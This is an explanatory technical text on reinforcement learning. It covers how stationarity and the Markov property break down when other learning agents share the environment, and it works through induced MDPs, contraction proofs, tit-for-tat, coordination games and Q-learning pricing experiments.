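# Stationarity assumptions in single-agent models when other learning agents share the environment

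## Stationary models and how other agents are folded into them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of one agent and an environment that responds to the agent's actions with fixed probabilities. Researchers have used MDPs to prove that certain algorithms learn the best possible behaviour. They have also used MDPs or closely related models to prove theorems about safety, such as theorems on whether an agent will learn to resist interruption or will tend to gather power.

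A stationary model assumes that the probabilities of an action's consequences are fixed. This assumption is hard to meet when other agents are present, because people, firms and other AI systems notice what an agent does and adjust to it, so the same action no longer has the same consequences. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the single-agent model "solipsistic" because it can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. That restriction is sometimes harmless, since some agents do behave in a fixed way. Knowing when it is harmless requires seeing where it enters the mathematics.

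### One agent and fixed rules

A state fully describes the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the choices open to the agent in that state. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the numerical reward the agent receives for taking a in s. A policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state.

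Rewards over many steps are usually added up using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give two equivalent interpretations of γ. In the first, an agent with γ near 1 is farsighted, while one with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next reward. In the second, 1 − γ is the probability that the process ends after any given step, as when a vehicle's battery fails. A γ below 1 keeps the total finite, at no more than the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total when the agent starts in that state and follows that policy.

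The model assumes two properties. The Markov property means that the current state contains everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. Stationarity means that the probabilities governing transitions and rewards do not change over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) identifies stationarity as the key assumption in defining an MDP. A process can have one property without the other, although the same survey at one point describes the Markov property as "denoting a stationary environment". For example, a shop's customers may behave differently in December. Yesterday's sales may add nothing to what today's state and the date already reveal, but the probabilities still change with the date. A vending machine that gives a free drink for every tenth coin and shows no counter follows a fixed rule, but what is visible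 on the front is not enough to predict what it will do. Adding the date to the state in the first case, and the coin count in the second, restores the missing property.

A model is stationary if its transition function T and reward function R stay fixed over time. The sequence of states that a learning agent passes through still shifts, because the agent keeps changing its own policy, as Albrecht and colleagues point out.

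With these pieces in place, write V(s) for the value of state s under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward the best action earns now plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Each state has one such equation, and together these equations have exactly one solution.

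The V on the right is the same function as the V on the left, applied one step later. This is correct only if starting from s′ tomorrow poses the same problem as starting from s′ today, which stationarity guarantees. Stationarity also has a large practical benefit. As Littman notes, every MDP has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, so the agent can choose its action from the current state alone, without tracking time, remembering its history or randomizing.

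Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the model with a Mars rover that has to get back to its base. The rover can drive straight down a steep slope, which brings it home (reward +10) or destroys it (−10) with equal probability, so this route is worth 0. It can also take a longer route past two sites, with a reward of −1 at each and a 0.3 chance of getting stuck on the way (−3). The longer route is worth more than 3 even with a discount factor of 0.95. The Bellman equation takes the maximum of the two values, so the rover should choose the longer route.

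### Folding the others in

Lloyd Shapley introduced the stochastic game, a game-theoretic model with several agents, in 1953. Littman's paper brought it to AI researchers, as he recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. They usually call it a Markov game. Like an MDP, it has a set of states, but each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on what all the agents do at once. A Markov game with only one agent is an MDP, and one with only one state is a repeated game.

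In a Markov game, "the optimal policy" loses its usual meaning. As Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the value an agent obtains is a function of the joint policy, so the best it can do depends partly on what the others choose. Game theorists address this with equilibrium concepts. A more modest approach is to hold the others' policies fixed and study the problem that remains for the agent.

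What remains is an MDP, and the derivation takes two lines. Pick out agent i. Write a₋ᵢ for a combination of actions by everybody else, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others play that combination in state s. (If they choose independently, this is the product of their separate probabilities.) Then average the game's transition function T and agent i's reward function Rᵢ over what the others might do:

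Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over all the combinations a₋ᵢ. The others' actions have now disappeared from the left-hand sides. Only the state and agent i's own action are left, so Tᵢ and rᵢ define an ordinary single-agent problem, the induced MDP. Its Bellman equation has a solution, and that solution is agent i's best response to those particular policies. (Where rewards also depend on the next state, as in the version that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use, the averaging runs over next states and others' actions together. Nothing else changes.)

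Suppose the danger to the rover on the slope comes from a second vehicle instead of the terrain, and this vehicle wrecks the rover on half of all descents, regardless of what has happened before. The slope is still worth 0, and the long way is still better. No calculation inside the induced MDP could show that another agent causes the hazard.

The step is legitimate only when each of the other agents chooses its actions by a fixed function of the state, and agent i observes that state. The function may be random, and the agent using it may be highly skilled or hostile. For example, a chess program that has finished training and plays from the current position alone can be treated as part of the environment. But the function may not depend on anything outside the state, such as the date, a private memory, or what agent i did ten rounds ago. If it does, the weights π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) are no longer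 determined by s alone and can differ between two visits to the same state.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give a looser condition, which is slightly too weak: if the other agents are not learning, the environment is Markovian and single-agent algorithms suffice. An agent can follow a fixed rule and still respond to something the state leaves out, as the vending machine does. The Markov game's own Markov property does not prevent this, because it concerns how the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions and does not restrict how the players choose those actions. In Albrecht and colleagues' definition, a player's policy may depend on the whole history of the game.

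Enlarging the state can make a neighbour's behaviour fixed if the neighbour has a short memory, but not if it keeps learning. For example, if a neighbour responds to the agent's last move, adding that move to the state makes the neighbour fixed again. Adding the complete history would make every neighbour fixed, since even a learning algorithm is a fixed function of that history. But no complete history occurs twice within one unbroken run, so an agent that learns by returning to the same state many times would never revisit one, and theorems about finitely many states would no longer apply.

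When the other agents learn, the Markov game remains stationary because only the policies change, not the game's transition and reward functions. But if one agent models its situation as an MDP, that model's transition function Tᵢ and reward function rᵢ are averages that depend on the other agents' policies, so they can change as those agents learn.

### Independent and joint-action learners

An agent learning in such a setting can either average over the other agents' actions or account for them explicitly. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) called agents that take these two approaches independent learners and joint-action learners. An independent learner learns a value for each of its own actions from the rewards that follow them. It treats the other agents as part of the environment, either because it cannot observe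 their actions or because it ignores them. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and learns a value for each combination of actions.

In one of Claus and Boutilier's examples, two agents each have two actions, and both earn 10 if they make the same choice and 0 if they do not. Against a partner who picks at random, an independent learner comes to value each of its actions at 5. A joint-action learner instead stores four values, one for each pair of actions (10, 0, 0 and 10). To choose an action, it must also predict what its partner will do. In their method, it counts the partner's past choices, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and uses them to weight the four values.

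If the partner starts choosing its first action three times in four, the correct averages become 7.5 and 2.5, so both of the independent learner's numbers are out of date. The joint-action learner's four numbers are still right because they describe the game, not the partner. It only has to revise its forecast of the partner's actions.

This kind of joint-action learner must be able to see the other agents' actions, and its table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, Albrecht and colleagues count 216 combinations for three agents and 7,776 for five. More importantly, the learner still assumes stationarity, because it forecasts each partner's actions from counts over the whole past, which are a poor estimate if the partner has recently changed. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues accordingly list it among the algorithms that ignore change in other agents, alongside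 Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values by trial and error. Q-learning's convergence proof requires a stationary environment.

### Fixed, drifting and reactive neighbours

When another agent changes its policy, the damage depends at least as much on why it changes as on how fast. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe each of the other agents by a "policy generating function", which takes the history of observations and returns the policy that the agent will use next. This function helps to distinguish three cases, which need different treatment throughout.

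- **Fixed.** The function returns the same policy whatever the history. If that policy depends only on the observed state, the induced MDP is exact.
- **Exogenous drift.** The policy changes over time, but it would have changed in the same way whatever the agent had done. Commuters alter their routes when the school holidays begin, and a rival firm replaces its pricing software on a schedule that it set last year.
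- **Reactive change.** The policy that comes out depends on what the agent did. Commuters abandon a road because the agent's delivery vans have filled it.

A change in a neighbour's rule is reactive if the neighbour would now be following a different rule had the agent acted differently in the past. A neighbour can respond to the agent without changing its rule. For example, a driver who brakes whenever another car comes close is responding to that car, but the distance between the cars is part of the state, and the driver's rule stays the same. Reactive change occurs when the driver learns that this particular car always gives way and stops braking for it.

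The survey sorts opponents by how fast they change: those that do not adapt, those whose policy changes only slightly from one step to the next, and those that may switch abruptly. Speed matters to an agent trying to keep up, but it does not show whether an opponent is reacting to the agent or drifting independently, since either kind of change can be slow or sudden. The survey does address the cause of change when it discusses bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown rewards. The usual definition of regret remains usable if an adversary sets all the rewards before play begins, but not if the adversary adapts during play.

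"Learning" has to be understood broadly here. A deployed language model's replies depend on the conversation so far, so it is not a fixed part of the environment, even though its weights are often frozen. After three offers in bad faith, it may answer the fourth quite differently from how it would have answered the same words at the start. The weights fix the policy generating function, and the conversation is the history it takes as input. An agent whose state contains only the latest message therefore faces a neighbour that changes reactively, even without any retraining.

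### A running example

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the smallest setting in which all of this can happen. Two players meet round after round. In each round both choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect, and they receive the following payoffs (the agent's first, the other player's second):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
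| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns a player a higher reward whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The discount factor is 0.9, equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that any given round is the last. Each player sees the other's action after each round.

The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. As a Markov game, the repeated dilemma has only one state, so a policy that depends only on the state must cooperate with a constant probability, which tit-for-tat does not do. But if the state includes the agent's own last move, a tit-for-tat opponent's policy is a fixed function of the state. Whether a tit-for-tat player counts as fixed or reactive therefore depends on what the agent's state contains.

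Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use the same game for a case that is harder to classify. An opponent cooperates at random in a quarter of the rounds, and the agent learns the best reply. Then the opponent switches to tit-for-tat, and that reply is no longer optimal. The switch is exogenous drift if the opponent had always planned to make it at that round, and reactive change if the opponent made it in response to the agent's defections. In the reactive case, a more cooperative agent might never have seen the switch. The record of play up to that round can be identical in both cases.

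## How optimality proofs fail when a neighbour learns

In an MDP, the Bellman optimality equation has exactly one solution, and an agent can find it by trial and error without knowing the rules beforehand. Only some steps of the proof need the rules to stay fixed, so a learning neighbour affects some steps more than others.

### The proof when the rules are fixed

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation turns any guess V about the values of the states into a new guess, BV:

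(BV)(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

B is the Bellman operator. A solution of the Bellman equation is a fixed point of B, meaning a function that B leaves unchanged.

The proof begins by showing that B is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the gap between any two guesses. For two guesses V and W, let ‖V − W‖ be their difference in the state where they differ most. For a given state and action, the reward is the same under both guesses and cancels out. This leaves γ times the average difference over the next states, and an average cannot exceed the largest difference. Choosing the best action in each state cannot widen the gap, so ‖BV − BW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖. This calculation uses only the rewards and transition probabilities at a single moment, so it holds even if they change later.

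By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly, a procedure called value iteration, leads there from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, each application removes at least a tenth of the remaining error. This convergence requires the rules to stay fixed, because the theorem concerns repeated use of the same function. If T or R changes between two applications, the second one moves the guess towards a different point.

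Once the agent has the fixed point V*, it can choose an action in each state that attains the maximum. It gains nothing by randomizing, because a weighted average of action values cannot exceed the largest of them. If the rules are fixed, it also gains nothing by taking the time step into account, because the same V* applies at every step. If the rules change on a known schedule, the agent still doesn't need to randomize, but its best action in a given state may depend on the time step.

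Value iteration requires T and R, and Q-learning does without them. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each state-action pair, which estimates the discounted total from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves one of these numbers towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the bracket is what the Bellman operator would return, so each update is a noisy step of value iteration. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, list the conditions under which the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1:

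- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

A learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit to a pair meets the last condition. The rates sum to infinity, so an estimate can move far enough to correct any initial error, and their squares have a finite sum, so the noise dies out.

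Noise averages out only if the samples for a state-action pair all come from the same distribution. Stationarity ensures that this distribution does not depend on when the pair is visited, and the Markov property ensures that it does not depend on what happened before the visit. The lemma behind the theorem does tolerate a systematic error in the samples, as long as the error shrinks to zero. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind for an environment whose rules gradually stop changing. An agent can therefore still learn a best response to a neighbour that eventually stops learning, although the response will suit only the neighbour's final policy.

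### A fixed point that moves

Suppose the rules change from step to step. Let Bₜ be the Bellman operator for the rules at step t, and let Vₜ* be its fixed point. Csáji and Monostori (2008) observed in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* that each Bₜ is still a contraction, but each may have a different fixed point.

Suppose that the agent knows the current rules exactly and applies Bₜ once per step, and that the fixed point shifts by at most d per step. Let eₜ be the gap between the agent's estimate and Vₜ*. Applying Bₜ shrinks the gap to at most γeₜ, and the shift then adds at most d:

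eₜ₊₁ ≤ γ eₜ + d

Over many steps the initial error fades, but the shifts leave an error of at most d + γd + γ²d + … = d / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a shift d of 0.01 per step can leave a permanent error of 1.0.

The full error does occur in some environments. One example is a single state with a single action, whose reward rises by 0.0001 each step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the fixed point is 100 times the current reward, so it rises by 0.01 per step, and value iteration's estimate eventually lags it by 1.0. The fixed point is itself too low because it assumes the reward stops rising today. Future rises add another 0.99 to the true value. An agent that knows today's rules perfectly therefore underestimates the state's value by almost 2.

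Csáji and Monostori give a more dramatic example. They alternate two artificial contractions with fixed points at 1 and −1, each shrinking distances by a factor of 0.9. Starting from 0, halfway between the fixed points, the sequence runs to 1.9, −3.61 and 5.149, and eventually swings between about 19 and −19. The gap between the estimate and the current fixed point approaches 20, which is d / (1 − γ) for a shift of 2. These functions are designed to overshoot, but a Bellman operator does not overshoot in this way because raising the estimates for the next states never lowers its result.

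A small change in the rules can also produce a much larger shift in the fixed point. Csáji and Monostori proved that changing the rewards by at most ε moves the optimal values by at most ε / (1 − γ). For changes in the transition probabilities, their bound has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. In *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2026) treats a changing environment as a sequence of contractions and bounds the movement of the fixed point by the change in the operator divided by 1 − γ. A change in rewards can thus be multiplied by 1 / (1 − γ) twice, first when it moves the fixed point and again when the agent tries to track it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the combined factor can reach 10,000.

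Wrong values matter only if they lead to worse actions. Csáji and Monostori quote a standard bound on the resulting loss, which says that an agent acting on values with an error of e loses at most 2γe / (1 − γ) compared with the optimum. For e = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

All of these are worst cases, and Csáji and Monostori found milder effects in their experiments. In a scheduling task with 20 machines and other resources, they removed a resource, added one, or changed the list of jobs partway through learning. Continuing with the obsolete values worked much better than starting again. They also ran a close relative of Q-learning in 1,000 random grid worlds, where an agent had to find a goal while avoiding mines, and changed the rules at every step. The average cost of an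 episode was −55.5 without any changes (lower is better). It rose to −6.8 under the largest changes to the costs, and to 46.0 under the largest changes to the chance that the agent moved in a random direction. Part of the second rise occurred because allowing larger changes also made random moves more common on average, which made the task harder. Still, a learning neighbour can alter both the rewards and the transitions of the induced MDP, and changes to the transitions seem to be more damaging.

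For agents that learn from samples, Csáji and Monostori proved a weaker version of the Q-learning theorem. If the fixed points eventually stay within a distance ρ of some function, and the usual conditions on noise and learning rates hold, the estimates end up within 4ρ / (1 − γ) of that function. This bound is useful when an environment fluctuates slightly around a stable average, but much less so when a neighbour's behaviour can vary widely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the running example, the best reply to a permanent cooperator is worth 50 and the best reply to a permanent defector is worth 10. If the neighbour might do either, ρ is 20, and the theorem guarantees only that the estimates end up within 800 of the midpoint, 30, although every possible value lies between 0 and 50. Csáji and Monostori left open what happens when the drift has no limit.

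### Learning rates that shrink

The convergence theorem requires learning rates that shrink towards zero, which makes the learner slow to adapt when its neighbour keeps changing. With a rate of 1/n and no future rewards to consider, an action's estimate is the average of all its rewards so far, so the thousandth reward has a weight of one thousandth.

In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, the correct value of the first action rises from 5 to 7.5 when the partner stops choosing at random and picks that action three times in four. Suppose an independent learner has tried the action 1,000 times by then and values it at 5. With a learning rate of 1/n, it needs 9,000 further trials before its estimate comes, on average, within 0.25 of the new value, compared with 45 trials at a constant rate of 0.05.

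The constant rate also has a drawback, which is that the estimate never settles. In this game it keeps fluctuating around 7.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) shows more generally that with a constant rate, the estimates converge to a probability distribution instead of a single point, even in an ordinary MDP.

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, worked out how to balance the two errors. For a learner with a constant rate η, the bound on total squared error includes a noise term that grows roughly in proportion to η and a term for the target's movement that grows as 1/η². The rate that minimizes the bound increases with the cube root of the movement and decreases with the cube root of the noise. Khodadadian also proved, for a simple version of the problem and over a certain range of movement, that no method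 can improve on this minimized bound by more than a constant factor, even if it can see future observations.

To set this rate, the learner must either know how much the target will move or have extra unbiased observations of it. The result covers only linear updates, such as those for estimating the value of a given policy, so it excludes Q-learning, which takes a maximum over actions. More importantly here, Khodadadian assumes that the sequence of rules is fixed in advance, whatever the learner's estimates. This assumption fits seasonal traffic but not a neighbour that reacts to the agent.

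Other methods deliberately discard old estimates, an approach that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues categorise as "forget". In *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), the estimate for an action that the agent no longer tries moves back towards a baseline by a constant fraction at each step. A constant learning rate has no effect on such an action, so a low estimate would stay low long after the action had become worthwhile again. If the baseline is high enough, the decay eventually leads the agent to try the action again.

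### A world that is not Markovian

All of these methods treat change as a function of time. Under exogenous drift, the transition probabilities have the form Tₜ(s′ | s, a), and adding t to the state in principle recovers an ordinary MDP.

Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011) argued in *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian* that a learning neighbour causes a deeper problem, the loss of the Markov property. Two histories of the same length can bring the agent to the same state but leave the neighbour with different policies. If the agent then takes the same action in both cases, the probabilities of the next state can differ. The difference comes from past events that the current state does not record, which violates the Markov property. Adding the time step to the state does not restore the property, because the time step is the same in both histories. The argument applies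 only if the neighbour's actions affect the agent's transitions or rewards. Otherwise, the agent's problem remains an MDP whatever the neighbour learns.

For an independent learner this is worse than drift, because the moving operator Bₜ is no longer well defined. Bₜ depends on the probabilities Tₜ(s′ | s, a), and with a reactive neighbour these depend on what the agent has done up to step t. Averaging over the histories that the agent's policy tends to produce would give a result that changes with the policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the environment from one agent's perspective as the game together with everyone's policies and learning rules.

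One can still freeze the neighbour's policy at each step, compute the fixed point Vₜ* for that policy, and measure how closely the agent follows it. But Vₜ* is the highest return the agent could get if the neighbour never reacted again, so an agent can follow it perfectly and still do badly, as happens against tit-for-tat.

### The calculation against tit-for-tat

In the running example, where the discount factor is 0.9, three simple policies have the following values against tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's previous move:

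- **Always cooperating** earns 3 in every round, for a total of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.
- **Alternating, starting with defection,** earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 26.3.
- **Always defecting** earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14.

A Q-learner that ignores past rounds has only one state, so it stores one value for cooperating and one for defecting. If it starts by choosing between them at random with equal probability, tit-for-tat cooperates in half of the rounds, independently of the learner's choice in that round. Defecting earns 5 or 1, an average of 3, and cooperating earns 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the learner assigns them the same future value, and its estimates settle at 30 for defecting and 28.5 for cooperating. It therefore switches to defecting. Its estimated total is 30,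 but constant defection earns only 14.

Starting with a different mixture would not change the ranking. If tit-for-tat cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds, defecting earns 1 + 4q on average, which is always more than the 3q from cooperating. A learner that cooperates 95% of the time comes to value defecting at 48 and cooperating at about 46. When it therefore switches to defecting 95% of the time, the value of defecting falls to 12. The estimate of 48 correctly reflected the rewards that followed occasional defections, but those rewards were available only because the learner usually cooperated.

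The learner in this example can meet every condition on exploration and learning rates, but its estimates converge to the wrong ranking because the Markov property fails. Convergence alone is therefore no evidence that an agent has modelled its situation correctly. The learner could behave well without memory, since always cooperating requires none.

Tracking the opponent more accurately would not help. When tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, an agent that assumes it will always cooperate values defecting at 50 and cooperating at 48. When tit-for-tat is about to defect, the agent assumes it will always defect, and values defecting at 10 and cooperating at 9. The agent defects in both cases, even though it knows exactly what its opponent will do next.

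Adding the learner's own last move to the state solves this by making tit-for-tat a fixed neighbour. The correct values are then as follows.

| Learner's last move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated (or first round) | 30 | 29.3 |
| Defected | 27 | 25.3 |

Cooperating is now the better choice in both states, and Q-learning will learn this because its convergence theorem applies again. The margin in the first row is only 0.7, because a single defection gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, which is a loss of 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor below two thirds, defecting would be the better choice there.

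### Adding the neighbour's memory to the state

Tit-for-tat does not learn, but the same remedy works in principle for neighbours that do, because a learning algorithm is also a fixed rule. Let m stand for everything the neighbour carries over from one step to the next, such as a table of values, a count of past events or the weights of a neural network. The neighbour takes action b with probability π(b | s, m). After the step, its memory becomes m′ with probability U(m′ | m, s, a, b, s′). If neither π nor U changes, then the pair (s, m) is the state of an MDP with transition function

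T⁺(s′, m′ | s, m, a) = Σ π(b | s, m) · T(s′ | s, a, b) · U(m′ | m, s, a, b, s′)

where the sum runs over the neighbour's actions b. Nothing on the right-hand side changes over time, so the enlarged problem has a Bellman operator with one fixed point and an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. That policy takes account of what each action teaches the neighbour, because a change in m is now a change of state like any other. Algorithms that model how others learn try to approximate it.

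The assumption that U stays fixed can fail, because people change how they learn and companies replace their algorithms. Even when it holds, the agent usually cannot observe the neighbour's memory, m, and has to infer it from what the neighbour does. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent works with a probability distribution over the states it might be in. If the neighbour is also trying to infer what the agent has learned, each needs a model of the other's model, and Lin and colleagues note that this recursion can continue to any depth.

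In 2000, Choi, Yeung and Zhang proposed a more manageable model, the hidden-mode MDP, for systems such as lifts, where the pattern of demand changes over the day. The environment is always in one of a few modes, each an ordinary MDP, and the agent cannot see which one. Terry and Grammel (2020), in *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes*, explain why this model suits learning neighbours badly. It assumes few modes and infrequent switches, but how the environment looks to the agent depends on every other agent's policy, so the number of modes would be enormous, and learners may change their policies all the time. The modes also switch independently of the agent's actions, so the model describes exogenous drift but not reactive change. Terry and Grammel cite a proof that even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve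 with a moderate amount of memory. No efficient method is known for any PSPACE-complete problem.

The number of values m can take is another obstacle. A neighbour that stores just 50 action values, each rounded to one of 100 levels, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible memories, and a modern neural network's policy depends on millions of numbers. Lin and colleagues point out that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical, and that different weights can produce the same behaviour. They propose that agents instead write their policies as readable programs, which a language model can interpret. They report success in several small matrix games and a cooperative foraging task, but the neighbour must disclose its program. Csáji and Monostori had already considered modelling environmental change with a higher-level MDP, and judged that the resulting problems would very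 likely have no practically efficient solution.

If the memory has no maximum size, the enlarged state space is infinite and the usual convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply. *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (2025) shows that the algorithm itself can also fail. In its simulations of a load-balancing problem with infinitely many states, Q-learning failed to stabilize the load, even with learning rates that satisfied the classical conditions.

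Finally, the agent may have no way to reset the neighbour's memory. The convergence theorem assumes that the agent can return to every state and try each action there again and again. But a neighbour that counts past moves, as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner does, never returns to an earlier count. Even a small memory can be irreversible. A player that cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever, needs only one bit to record whether the agent has ever defected. Against this player the agent can earn 30 by always cooperating. If it defects once to find out what happens, it can earn at most 10 from the next round onwards, and cooperating again will not restore the other player's cooperation.

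## What happens when single-agent learners share an environment

The convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies when other agents in the environment are also learning, and nobody can predict where the learners will end up. In experiments, groups of single-agent learners have settled on good outcomes, settled on poor ones, or cycled without settling. Researchers usually compare the result with an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

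### Coordination games

Learners are most likely to succeed when they all receive the same reward. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, pairs of independent learners coordinated quickly, and each of the two matching outcomes came up in about half of the trials. Chance determines which action first earns slightly more reward. Both agents then choose that action more often, which raises its expected reward further. Joint-action learners were only slightly faster, because weighting their stored values by a forecast of the partner's action gives nearly the same values that an independent learner stores.

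The same feedback can also lead to a poor outcome. In the penalty game, each agent has three actions and both receive the number shown, where k is zero or negative:

| | Partner's 1st action | Partner's 2nd action | Partner's 3rd action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's 1st action** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent's 2nd action** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent's 3rd action** | k | 0 | 10 |

Early on, both agents choose almost at random. Each agent's first and third actions then earn (10 + k) / 3 on average and its second earns 2/3, so the second looks best whenever k is below −8. With k at −100, the learners were almost certain to settle on the outcome worth 2. That outcome is an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing its action alone, but two other equilibria are worth 10. The learners reached one of those two more often when k was closer to zero.

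A joint-action learner has enough information to notice this, because it has stored the value of 10. With k at −10, Claus and Boutilier tried three exploration rules that use this information. The first valued each action by its best possible outcome, and did badly because there are two best outcomes and the agents had no guidance on which to aim for. The second weighted the best outcome by the chance that the partner would choose the matching action, and reached an outcome worth 10 every time. The third mixed the best outcome with the ordinary expected value, and did equally well with fewer losses along the way. An independent learner cannot use any of these rules, because it stores only one value for each action.

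The climbing game shows learners improving step by step and then getting stuck. Again both agents, A and B, receive the number shown:

| | A's 1st action | A's 2nd action | A's 3rd action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B's 1st action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B's 2nd action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B's 3rd action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The penalties of −30 deter both agents from their first two actions, so they begin by playing their third, which earns 5. B then discovers that its second action earns 6, and after that A discovers that its own second action earns 7. They stay there because they would both have to switch at once to reach 11, and an agent that switches alone gets −30.

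Claus and Boutilier concluded that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium in repeated games with a common reward. Their theorem requires the usual conditions on learning rates, and it also requires exploration to fade so that each agent eventually plays the action it currently estimates to be best. They supported the theorem with an informal argument and doubted its practical value in complicated games. Fading exploration lets the agents settle, but it also makes each step toward equilibrium take longer than the last.

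### Learners that never settle

Q-learners may never converge when their interests conflict. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) analyzes every type of two-player, two-action game. The learners have no memory of past rounds, and each takes the action it currently values most, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it picks at random. The paper makes the learning steps infinitely small, which turns the learning process into a set of differential equations.

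The learners always converge to an equilibrium if no pair of actions gives both players a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. If such a pair exists, they may cycle instead, and in games whose only equilibrium requires randomizing, they never settle.

Wunder and colleagues studied learners in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always the better reply, so mutual defection is the equilibrium, even though both players would earn more by cooperating. The learners end up defecting from some starting values, but from others they cycle without ever repeating exactly. In one such run they averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, well above the 1 each would get at equilibrium.

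The loop arises because Q-learning updates only the estimated value of the action just taken. While both players cooperate, each rarely tries defection, so its estimate of defection's value rises slowly. When that estimate overtakes the one for cooperation, the player switches, and its partner's rewards fall sharply. The partner eventually defects as well, which lowers the first player's estimates. Meanwhile, an action that a player has stopped choosing keeps much of its old value, so cooperation can again have the highest estimated value for both. The cooperative stretches have a length proportional to 1/ε, and the less the players explore, the closer they come to cooperating all the time.

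Neither player in this loop has learned a best response. A learner that smoothly shifts probability towards whichever action gives a higher reward goes straight to mutual defection and earns 1. The Q-learners earn more because their estimates are out of date. This result is idealized, with two actions and no memory, but it shows that a reward above the equilibrium level is not by itself a sign that learners have found a clever strategy. The same caution applies to experiments with competing sellers.

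### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Economists worry that pricing software might learn to collude without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by letting Q-learning programs set prices against each other in simulated markets.

In the basic version, two firms with equal costs sell similar but not identical products. Each period, both simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price (the single-period equilibrium) to just above the monopoly price (which maximizes joint profit). The competitive price is about 47% above cost, and the monopoly markup is about twice as large.

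Each program's state consists of both prices from the previous period, which gives it 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. With this memory, a program could treat a tit-for-tat rival as a stationary part of its environment, but not a rival that is also learning. Calvano and colleagues reduced exploration over time and stopped a run once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs reached that point, which took 850,000 periods on average at intermediate settings. By then, each program was choosing at random only about once in 5,000 periods.

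They measured the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

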